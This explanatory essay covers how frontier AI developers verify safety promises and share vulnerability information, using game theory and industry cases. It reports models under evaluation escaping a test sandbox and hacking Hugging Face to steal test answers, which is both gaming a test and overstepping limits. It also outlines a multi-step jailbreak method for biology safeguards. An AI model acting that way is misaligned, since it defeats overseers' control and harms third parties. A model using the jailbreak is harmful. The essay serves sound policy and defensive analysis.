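# How AI developers can verify each other's safety commitments and share safety information

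## Why AI developers need ways to check and inform each other

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they compete for customers, researchers, investment and computer chips. They also promise to test their systems for dangerous abilities before release, to guard them against theft, and to stop if testing reveals something they cannot control. Safety work takes time and money, so a company that keeps these promises while its rivals break theirs may fall behind. Rivals and other outsiders can seldom tell whether a company is keeping its promises. Since about 2019, researchers and companies have been working on ways to address this problem, from sharing news of security flaws to proposals for a joint slowdown that each side could check.

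### The companies and what they do

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). *California SB 53* (2025), the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. The largest training runs probably passed that threshold in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. This threshold is only a rough guide to capability, because a better training method can produce the same capability with fewer operations.

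A model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, and training sets those numbers. During training, a program gives the model an example or a task, measures how far the output falls short and adjusts the numbers slightly. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. Running the model uses the numbers, without changing them, to produce an answer, a piece of software or a series of actions on a computer. Training and running both take compute, which can mean either the processing, counted in operations, or the chips that do it. A developer can run a finished model inside the company for months before any customer sees it, so a safety promise that applies only to release doesn't cover that period.

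Developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or tendencies, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives the people operating it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI, for example, has promised to halt development of any system that reaches its framework's top risk tier, "critical", until stronger safeguards exist (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and update it every year. But the developer still usually sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether a result has crossed a threshold.

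### Caution as a collective action problem

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, explains how competition can lead companies to cut safety work. Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and coming first is worth more than coming second. If one company moves people and money from safety testing to development, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, so the others have a reason to cut safety testing too. Once all of them have cut, each has roughly the same expected place as before, but a riskier product. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest.

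Drug makers also race to market, but they don't usually cut safety to get there first. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which together make a company pay for its own safety failures. They thought all three were weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and even developers have trouble measuring it. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. Regulators lack technical knowledge, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move. Laws such as California's have since strengthened regulation a little. The argument also assumes that being first is an advantage, which may be false. Askell and colleagues acknowledge evidence that latecomers often do better, and they present their analysis as the pessimistic case.

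Verification means that someone other than the promiser checks a promise, using evidence the promiser cannot easily fake. Much of the case for it rests on one detail of Askell and colleagues' definition. In the textbook version of the problem, a company gains by defecting whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each company gains by defecting given what it *expects* the others to do, and evidence can change those expectations. If a company cuts corners only because it assumes its rival does, credible evidence about the rival may be enough to change its conduct. If it would cut corners regardless, evidence alone will not help and an agreement also needs penalties. Journalists tend to use the harsher textbook version, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Which version fits the AI industry depends on the payoffs.

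This kind of cooperation still allows most competition. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper, describes developers who take proper precautions and still compete in everything else. It adds that companies are more likely to take these precautions when they are confident that their competitors will too.

### Informing, agreeing and proving

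Companies that want to escape this trap have three separate tasks: warning each other about dangers, agreeing on good practice, and proving that they keep their promises. A security breach that came to light in July 2026 involved all three tasks.

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation on two models, one an unreleased research prototype, in a closed test environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. The attack involved more than 17,000 separate actions, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Nolan reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.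 Anthropic and Meta then reviewed their own tests and reported similar escapes, according to a letter from US Senator Bernie Sanders to the companies' leaders. The order of events suggests that OpenAI's disclosure helped bring the failures at the other two companies to light.

Developers who learn of a model's escape still have to decide how to respond. For example, they need to agree on whether every test of hacking ability should run on machines with no route to the internet, and on how soon a developer must warn a company that the developer's model has attacked. Until they agree, each developer will decide for itself and will be tempted to choose the least demanding answer.

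OpenAI announced that it was tightening its test security, and that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. A rival deciding whether to accept similar restrictions has only OpenAI's word for this. Outsiders also could not determine whether the episode had reached the "critical" tier at which OpenAI had pledged to pause. Nolan wrote at the end of July that several safety experts believed it might have, and OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

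Verification and information sharing depend on each other. A verifier (the person, body or device that does the checking) can do little with a promise of "better test security" but can check a ban on running such tests on networked machines. Developers are unlikely to agree on that ban until someone has reported a model escaping during a test. A company that reports its failures also looks worse than a rival that hides them, so honest reporting will not last long unless someone can detect unreported failures.

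### From verifiable claims to an industry body

Askell and colleagues set out conditions that favour cooperation and proposed strategies such as joint research on shared problems and more outside oversight of development. Meanwhile, a larger group was working on how a company could show that it deserved trust. Dozens of contributors from OpenAI, Google, universities and policy institutes took part, and the work grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and was published a year later as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). They started from the complaint that AI companies' ethics principles were not binding and that outsiders could not check whether the companies followed them. They pointed out that air passengers trust an aircraft maker mainly because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, rather than its publicity.

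Brundage and colleagues' central idea is the verifiable claim, a statement that could be false and whose likelihood others can judge from evidence and argument. "An outside team tested this model for hacking ability before release" is a verifiable claim, unlike "We take safety seriously." This standard is looser than formal verification in computer science, which seeks mathematical proof. They proposed ten mechanisms to support such claims.

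| Group | Mechanism | Purpose | Recommendation in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | An alternative to the developer's assessment of itself | A task force studies how to conduct and fund audits |
| Institutions | Red-team exercises | Testers play the attacker and look for possible misuse | Developers run them and share practices and tools |
| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Rewards for people who find and report flaws | Developers pilot them |
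| Institutions | Sharing of AI incidents | Wider knowledge of how systems misbehave | Developers share more, partly through joint channels |
| Software | Audit trails | Records of how a developer built and deployed a system | Standards bodies draw up requirements for safety-critical uses |
| Software | Interpretability | Understanding of what happens inside a model | Developers and funders support research useful for auditing |
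| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Firmer backing for promises about personal data | Developers build, share and use common tools |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Chip features that support claims about privacy and security | Industry and academia develop such features for AI chips |
| Hardware | High-precision compute measurement | Exact accounts of the computing power behind a project | At least one developer measures a single project in great detail |
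| Hardware | Compute support for academia | Capacity for outsiders to test industry's claims | Governments pay for much more of it |

OpenAI announced that it would look to adopt several of the ten mechanisms. The list serves many audiences. Brundage and colleagues illustrate the need for it with four questions, which come from a user, a regulator, an academic and a developer wondering whether its competitors cut corners. Auditing, incident sharing, secure hardware and compute measurement are most useful to a developer that needs to rely on a rival, while bounties and privacy tools mainly help the public judge a company.

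The group also acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified, and that checking would not be enough unless governments and standards bodies aligned developers' incentives with the public interest. A pledge to stop training if a certain danger appears, for example, is hard to verify. An inspector can confirm that the company has a procedure for stopping, but cannot confirm in advance that the company will follow it.

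Three years later, on 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Anthropic's founding announcement, *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), lists four aims: to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to share knowledge with policymakers, academics and others, and to support uses of AI against major social problems. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and in March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement on sharing information. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), applicants must show a track record of safety through documentation, review processes and research. The founding aims cover informing and agreeing, but they don't include verifying that members keep their promises after they join. All six members are American, so the Forum is far from covering all frontier developers.

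### "Pacing the Frontier"

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement of 28 July 2026, many of the AI developers' own employees asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without necessarily halting development. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems would do much of the work of building their successors. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The employees argued that society may need to buy time, but that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

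The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatures, 267, were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved that evening (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub). The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios.

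Its modest wording, which doesn't ask any company to slow down now, probably explains some of this breadth. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" but want the option of one, with a third party's support when the time comes. Some want more. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, added a personal comment that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". The signatures are good evidence that people inside the companies think the tools are missing, but weaker evidence of how many would agree to use them.

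Four days before the statement, a different coalition had published a letter defending open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Willison recounts that 235 companies eventually signed the letter. OpenAI was one of the later signers, so it signed both texts. The two positions are compatible in principle, but the closer freely available models come to the frontier, the less an agreement among a few developers can control.

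In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Representative Josh Gottheimer (2026) backed the request to Washington and called for mandatory rules. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had called for one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, had already written beside his signature on the petition that he would like developers to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before Washington gets involved.

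## Judging whether an agreement can hold

Developers who coordinate voluntarily, as Schulman proposed, may have no court or regulator to enforce their agreement. Such an agreement lasts only while every member expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Companies can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to make a rough test of whether an agreement meets this condition before they pay for inspectors or monitoring equipment.

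### A game between two companies

Suppose two frontier developers, A and B, agree to take a costly precaution. Every quarter, each developer either keeps the agreement or secretly breaks it. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is A's payoff for the quarter, and the second is B's.

| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
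| A breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the companies make this choice only once, each earns more by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. Company A earns 5 instead of 3 by breaking it if B keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if B breaks it. B faces the same choice, so both break the agreement and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each by keeping it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the harsher textbook version of the collective action problem.

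Companies that face each other every quarter can punish a breach. Suppose a verifier has a chance q of catching a breaker in each quarter, and that the agreement then ends for good, so that both companies earn 1 per quarter from then on. Let d be the weight that a company gives to the next quarter compared with the current one. At d = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next quarter is worth 0.9 now, and the same payoff a quarter later is worth 0.81. Breaking the agreement for one quarter brings an extra 5 − 3 = 2 at once. If the verifier notices, the breach costs 3 − 1 = 2 in every later quarter, which adds up to d(3 − 1)/(1 − d) in today's terms. Cheating doesn't pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

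q × d(3 − 1)/(1 − d) ≥ 5 − 3, which means q ≥ (5 − 3)(1 − d) / (d(3 − 1)).

The chance of detecting cheating each quarter must be at least 11% when d = 0.9 and 67% when d = 0.6. Below d = 0.5, the required chance exceeds 100%, so even a perfect verifier could not make the agreement hold. The threshold is the same for a company that plans to keep cheating until the verifier catches it.

Over a single quarter, d depends little on ordinary impatience and mostly on the chance that the competition will still be open when the punishment arrives. If a company sees a 10% chance each quarter that someone will gain a decisive lead, meaning one that later punishment cannot undo, its d is about 0.9. If it sees a 40% chance, its d is about 0.6. So when a decisive lead seems near, later punishment deters less and verification must be much better. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that very rapid progress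 would make responsible development more like a one-shot game. A developer that believes it is close to automating AI research is likely to have a low d for this reason. An inspection scheme could hold an agreement together one year and fail the next because forecasts had changed, even if the inspectors were as good as before.

The formula also gives the minimum d for a known detection chance. If the best available verifier catches 30% of breaches per quarter, the agreement holds only among companies with a d of at least 0.77. For companies with a lower d, the designers can try to change the payoffs. At d = 0.6, an enforceable fine of 3, due the quarter after the breach, lowers the necessary detection chance from 67% to 42%. Reducing a lone breaker's payoff from 5 to 4, without a fine, lowers it from 67% to 33%.

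### False alarms, delays and outsiders

Verifiers also make mistakes. Suppose there is a 5% chance each quarter that a faulty reading or a misunderstanding convinces one company that the other has cheated. The chance that the agreement lasts three years (12 quarters) is then 0.95^12, or about 54%. False alarms end the other 46% of agreements even though nobody cheated. They also make cheating more tempting, because an agreement that will probably collapse anyway is less worth protecting. At d = 0.9, the chance of an alarm when a company really is cheating must now be 21% rather than 11% to deter cheating.

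One remedy is to end the agreement only if two independent checks both report a breach. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the joint rate is 0.25%, and false alarms end only about 3% of agreements in three years. But more cheating goes unnoticed. Two checks that each catch half of all breaches will both catch only a quarter of them, though that is still enough for the agreement to hold at d = 0.9. Another remedy is forgiveness, which Askell and colleagues mention as a way to stop an error from setting off a spiral of distrust. If the companies suspend the agreement for a year instead of ending it, a false alarm does far less harm. But the penalty for cheating is also smaller, so the required detection chance at d = 0.9, leaving false alarms aside, rises from 11% to 32%.

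Each extra member adds another source of false alarms. With six companies instead of two, and the same error rate per company, false alarms would end about 84% of agreements within three years. Every member must also pass the detection test separately, so the weak point is whichever company has most to gain from a breach or expects the race to end soonest. That may well be a company that has fallen behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified development race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which suggests that one breach can provoke another. Company boards may behave differently from participants in an experiment.

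Even certain detection may not deter cheating if it comes too late. Suppose two developers each earn 3 per quarter while both comply. If one cheats, it earns 5 per quarter for the k quarters before its rival finds out, and both earn 1 per quarter afterwards. If a developer values earnings next quarter at d times the same earnings now, cheating isn't profitable as long as d^k is at least one half. Detection can therefore take up to six quarters when d is 0.9, but only one when d is 0.6.

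*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies delay in a model closer to AI development. Two firms choose how fast to advance their capabilities, from a pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model.

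If the danger is low, the firms won't keep to the safe pace, however short the delay in detecting a firm that races. If the danger is moderate, restraint can hold up to some maximum delay. With a longer delay, a firm that races in secret builds a lead that its rival can't undo by the time it responds. If the danger is high enough, restraint can hold however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer, could shorten the delay.

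Companies outside the agreement weaken it as well. Suppose an outsider takes customers from members who hold back, so that joint restraint earns them 2 each instead of 3, while the other payoffs stay the same. The required detection chance then triples to 33% at d = 0.9, and at d = 0.6 no verifier is good enough. Axios reported in July 2026 that American developers and policymakers fear losing the frontier to China if they slow down alone. An agreement among only American developers would not remove that fear.

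### When assurance is enough

The incentives change if a company that breaks the agreement alone earns 2 instead of 5, perhaps because a disaster caused by its haste would hurt it too. Each company then does better by keeping the agreement if it expects its rival to keep it (3 rather than 2), and by breaking it if it expects its rival to break it (1 rather than 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game. If p is the probability that the rival keeps the agreement, a company should keep it when 3p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/2. Credible evidence that raises each company's estimate of p from 40% to 60% would therefore give both a reason to keep the agreement, without any threat of punishment.

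There is some evidence that AI developers are in this position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Such statements are easy to make, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives separate reasons to doubt that racing towards artificial general intelligence is the best choice whatever a rival does. It argues that racing increases shared dangers, makes rivals more likely to race and may bring smaller rewards than its advocates expect.

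The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows how an agreement's stability can depend on the danger from racing. In the model, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed of development. Restraint can be stable once a summary measure of the danger reaches (1 − g)(α − β). Unconditional racing stops being stable when the danger exceeds (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, those cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. Faster safety research favours restraint because the firms give up less growth by keeping to the safe pace.

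In this middle range, a firm cannot reach the safer outcome just by going first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the rival races throughout, and a leader that slows until the rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing.

Better information can backfire. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models firms that stop development irreversibly, learn of a rival's stop after a random delay, and worry that the rival may be the kind that never stops. If they trust each other too little, they race until disaster strikes. With more trust, they can stop together, but faster news tempts each firm to keep going until it sees that its rival has stopped. In a worked example where each firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being willing to stop, stopping together breaks down once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units of time. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only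 when the delay falls below about 0.56 units. A moderate improvement in monitoring could therefore leave each company waiting for the other.

### The five conditions for cooperation

According to Askell and colleagues, a company should cooperate if it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting, given how likely it thinks the other company is to cooperate. The comparison depends on that probability and four payoffs, and each of these five factors gives a condition that favours cooperation. OpenAI's companion article illustrates the conditions with examples, mostly from other industries.

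| Condition | Change in the example game | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High trust: others will probably reciprocate | p rises | Developers reveal what they spend on safety and commit publicly to high standards |
| Shared upside: joint cooperation is worth more | The 3 rises | Specialists from different companies meet to discuss fraud and risk |
| Low exposure: being the only one to cooperate costs less | The 0 rises | EU rules bar electronics with lead solder, so a maker that ignores them does little harm to those that comply |
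| Low advantage: being the only one to defect gains less | The 5 falls | A non-standard USB connector won't fit most devices |
| Shared downside: joint defection is worse | The 1 falls | After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, US operators created a body to inspect each other's plants |

The victim's payoff doesn't appear in the detection formula, which concerns only the company tempted to cheat. In the assurance game, however, raising that payoff from 0 to 0.5 lowers the trust each company needs from one half to one third. A clause that lets a company resume work quickly after a rival's breach could raise the victim's payoff.

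Companies may underestimate how bad the outcome would be if they all defected. Evidence of the danger can correct them without making that outcome worse, which nobody would want to do. Askell and colleagues warn that a close race makes cooperation harder, since a company gains more from cutting corners when its rival is just behind. They suggest that the nuclear industry's inspection body worked better than a similar programme in the chemical industry because a government regulator backed it and could impose penalties.

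### When information makes a race more dangerous

Even if trust helps, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason for developers to be cautious about telling each other as much as possible. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed ability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The table applies the paper's formulas to three cases.

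| Case | Risk of disaster if no team knows any team's ability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because a leading team can learn that a rival is close. When all abilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. Ignorance is always at least as safe as knowledge in this model, but making private knowledge public sometimes lowers the risk, as in the last row, where enmity is lower and ability matters little compared with cutting corners.

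Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck in its model of two states developing a dangerous military technology. A parameter called decisiveness controls how reliably a lead brings victory. In the paper's formula, a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, and 99% of the time at 10. Rivals who learn from public information that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger except in highly decisive races, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues' warning therefore applies best when a small lead decides the race, which is also when the detection formula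 is hardest to satisfy.

The gap between rivals also matters in related models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that a lagging state that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when technological leadership is very valuable, whether it holds depends on how far behind the laggard is.

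A safety warning can reveal a developer's progress to its rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that has found a real danger in its own system and can warn the people who would defend against it. A rival that sees the warning may infer that the developer is ahead, because dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects. In one numerical example, the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings. Advanced developers foresee this and report only 18% of the dangers they find, while less advanced ones report 28%. When developers can also warn the defenders confidentially, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and reporting rises to 31% for advanced developers and 33% for less advanced ones. The percentages depend on invented inputs, but they illustrate why a developer might warn a trusted intermediary about a danger it would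 not announce publicly.

Most of these dangers come from knowing how capable a rival is. Restraint in the two-company game becomes worthwhile when each company can tell whether the other is keeping its promise. To limit the dangers, a verifier could examine a developer's work in detail and tell rivals only whether the developer stayed within the agreed limit. But a report that a company is complying with a limit on capabilities still reveals something about its capabilities.

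### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured the payoffs in these models, and the companies would probably disagree about them. A company that thinks disaster is unlikely may see a prisoner's dilemma, while a more worried rival sees an assurance game, in which it prefers to cooperate as long as the other company does. Evidence of the other company's good conduct would then satisfy the worried company, but the less worried one would still cheat if it thought it could get away with it.

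Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is simplified, since real companies can keep an agreement to different degrees, break it unintentionally, or disagree about whether a particular act breaks it. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race to develop AI has a finish line, but companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, which would give them more chances to respond to a breach. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, although developers carry out much of it and an agreement could require them to do more.

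The models also treat each company as a single decision-maker. In practice, a chief executive, investors and employees may want different things, and an employee who objects to a breach may report one that inspectors would have missed. Someone judging a real proposal can allow for some of this uncertainty by trying a range of values in the detection formula, starting with the member that has the strongest reason to cheat.

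## Sharing vulnerabilities and threats between companies

The least demanding form of cooperation is for a developer that discovers a danger to warn its rivals. This doesn't require any company to slow down or let an inspector in. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats another's. But a useful warning may also reveal technical secrets or a weakness in the sender's product, or teach a reader how to cause harm.

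### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed its voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The agreement limits sharing to members and to three categories of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
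|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards); tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Suspected attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with biological or chemical weapons; cyberattacks; autonomous action |

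Information in the last category is probably the hardest to obtain, because such a warning also reveals the sender's progress and may make rivals speed up, as in Ding's model. In that model, the confidential warning goes to defenders, whereas every recipient in the Forum's channel is a competitor. Forum staff could pass on a warning without naming the sender, but with only six members, the others might guess who sent it.

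Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better filters, new evaluations and training data that closes a known safety gap.

The Frontier Model Forum has described the results only in general terms. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026), members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the channel to develop guidance and test questions for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

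Neither update gives the number of reports, a named case or the time between a warning and a fix. The agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether a member may withhold a serious finding or what happens to a member that misuses a rival's information. Both updates came too early to show whether the channel carried any warning about the Hugging Face breach in July.

### One jailbreak, from discovery to repair

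A hypothetical case shows the decisions that such a channel involves. A tester at company A finds that its model will reveal part of a dangerous biological procedure if the user breaks the request into small steps and presents them as corrections to a laboratory manual. The method works in 30 of 50 attempts. Trying it on rivals' public products might breach their terms of service and would produce more dangerous text, so company A leaves that test to the rivals.

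A must first decide what to strip out.

| Part of the finding | Does A send it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The structure of the request | Yes | Rivals need it to reproduce the flaw |
| The original dangerous question | No | Each rival can insert a test question of its own |
| The model's answer | No | It could help someone cause harm |
| The success rate and the type of safeguard that failed | Yes | Rivals learn how urgent the problem is and where to look |
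| Customer data, the filter's design, plans for new models | No | Rivals could profit from them and don't need them for a fix |

A could send less, for instance only that multi-step requests can defeat biology safeguards. That would reveal almost nothing, but nobody could use it to fix a model.

Next, A sends the finding to named security staff at the other five members and asks them to keep it from colleagues who develop or sell products. A could also warn a developer outside the Forum, but the legal protections that the members negotiated would not apply. Because the danger is biological, A might also brief a government testing body, whether or not the law requires a report.

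Deciding how quickly to share is harder. If A waits until it has repaired its own model, an attacker who already knows the trick can use it against the other five companies. If A sends everything at once, a leak could expose A before it has a defence. So A sends a short alert on Tuesday and the details on Thursday, once a temporary filter is running. If A had already seen attackers using the trick, it would have had good reason to send the details immediately.

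The rivals then test their own systems. Company B reproduces the flaw on Friday and has a filter in place a week later. Company C finds that its model refuses every version. Company D discovers a variant that gets past A's temporary filter and tells A, which strengthens the filter. The Forum's rules let all of them use the finding to build defences and tests, but not to advertise their own models as safer than A's.

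B could protect all its users at once because its model runs on computers it controls. A developer that releases its model's files can't recall the copies people download, so it needs the warning before release, when it may not yet belong to any sharing group.

### The example of cybersecurity

Banks, power companies and companies in other industries have exchanged warnings about hackers through information sharing and analysis centres since the late 1990s. A member that is attacked sends its centre technical traces, such as the internet address the attacker used. The centre's staff check the traces, remove the victim's name and pass them to other members, who can block the address within minutes. Senders use Traffic Light Protocol labels to show how far recipients may spread a message, from red (only the people who received it) to clear (anyone).

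These centres also had to overcome companies' legal caution. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts that US companies hesitated to share with competitors until regulators reassured them in 2014 and Congress passed legal protections in 2015. The law gave companies more certainty but didn't guarantee that they would share much. In 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the volume of warnings passing through the government's automated system had fallen sharply between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major federal contributor had stopped sharing. Nobody has a reliable count of the attacks the centres prevented, since a blocked attack often leaves little trace.

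An AI developer can copy the centres' use of trained staff, labels and removal of names, but its warnings differ from theirs. Any reader can use a working jailbreak, unlike an attacker's internet address, which is harmless to hold. A developer that reports a jailbreak is also admitting a defect in its own product, whereas a bank that reports an attack is describing someone else's crime.

The US government proposed its own AI sharing centre in July 2025. It still had no timeline for the centre by February 2026, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). In June, the Forum's executive director advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships would be faster (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). That advice suits the Forum, which runs one of those channels, but does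 less for developers who belong to none.

### Sharing data on copied models

The best-documented use of the Forum's channel concerns distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can also distil a model without permission by sending it millions of questions and training on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to another article in Just Security.

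Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information that would help them detect such campaigns. Sharing helps because the copiers spread their requests across companies. Suppose each company investigates any payment card linked to more than 100 accounts, and a copier uses one card for 60 accounts at each of three companies. No company would investigate the card on its own, but by pooling their data they would find that it was linked to 180 accounts.

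The NSA, CISA and FBI have since described the same tactic in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six Chinese firms that divided their operations among providers to avoid detection, and urged American companies to compare activity across model providers and cloud platforms.

The companies can compare some of this without handing over customers' conversations, for example by exchanging hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a text. If two companies hold the same fingerprint, they have almost certainly received the same prompt. But changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, so a careful copier can avoid a match by varying the wording. Account details and patterns of behaviour are harder to disguise, but sharing them exposes more about customers.

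The cooperation has been narrower than the headlines suggested. According to Just Security, Meserole told Congress that competition law had made Forum members cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillation, and that they had not yet discussed countermeasures. So the exchange may help a company recognise a suspicious account, but at the time of that testimony the members had no joint plan for responding to one.

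Whether this counts as safety work or commercial defence depends partly on whether the copied model keeps the original's safeguards. Anthropic and Meserole argue that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its protections. If the copier then releases the new model's files, anyone can use those abilities, and Just Security notes that users can cheaply remove any remaining refusals. This is a safety concern, but the companies also have a financial motive, because many of the Chinese models that allegedly learned from theirs are cheaper or free, as FDD points out.

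The safety argument would be stronger if the companies tested suspected copies and published how often each one helped with dangerous requests compared with the original. The argument would also apply to an American company that copied a model and removed its safeguards. Using the data to block fraudulent accounts is ordinary security, but using it to agree on which customers may buy access, or at what price, would look much more like protecting a market.

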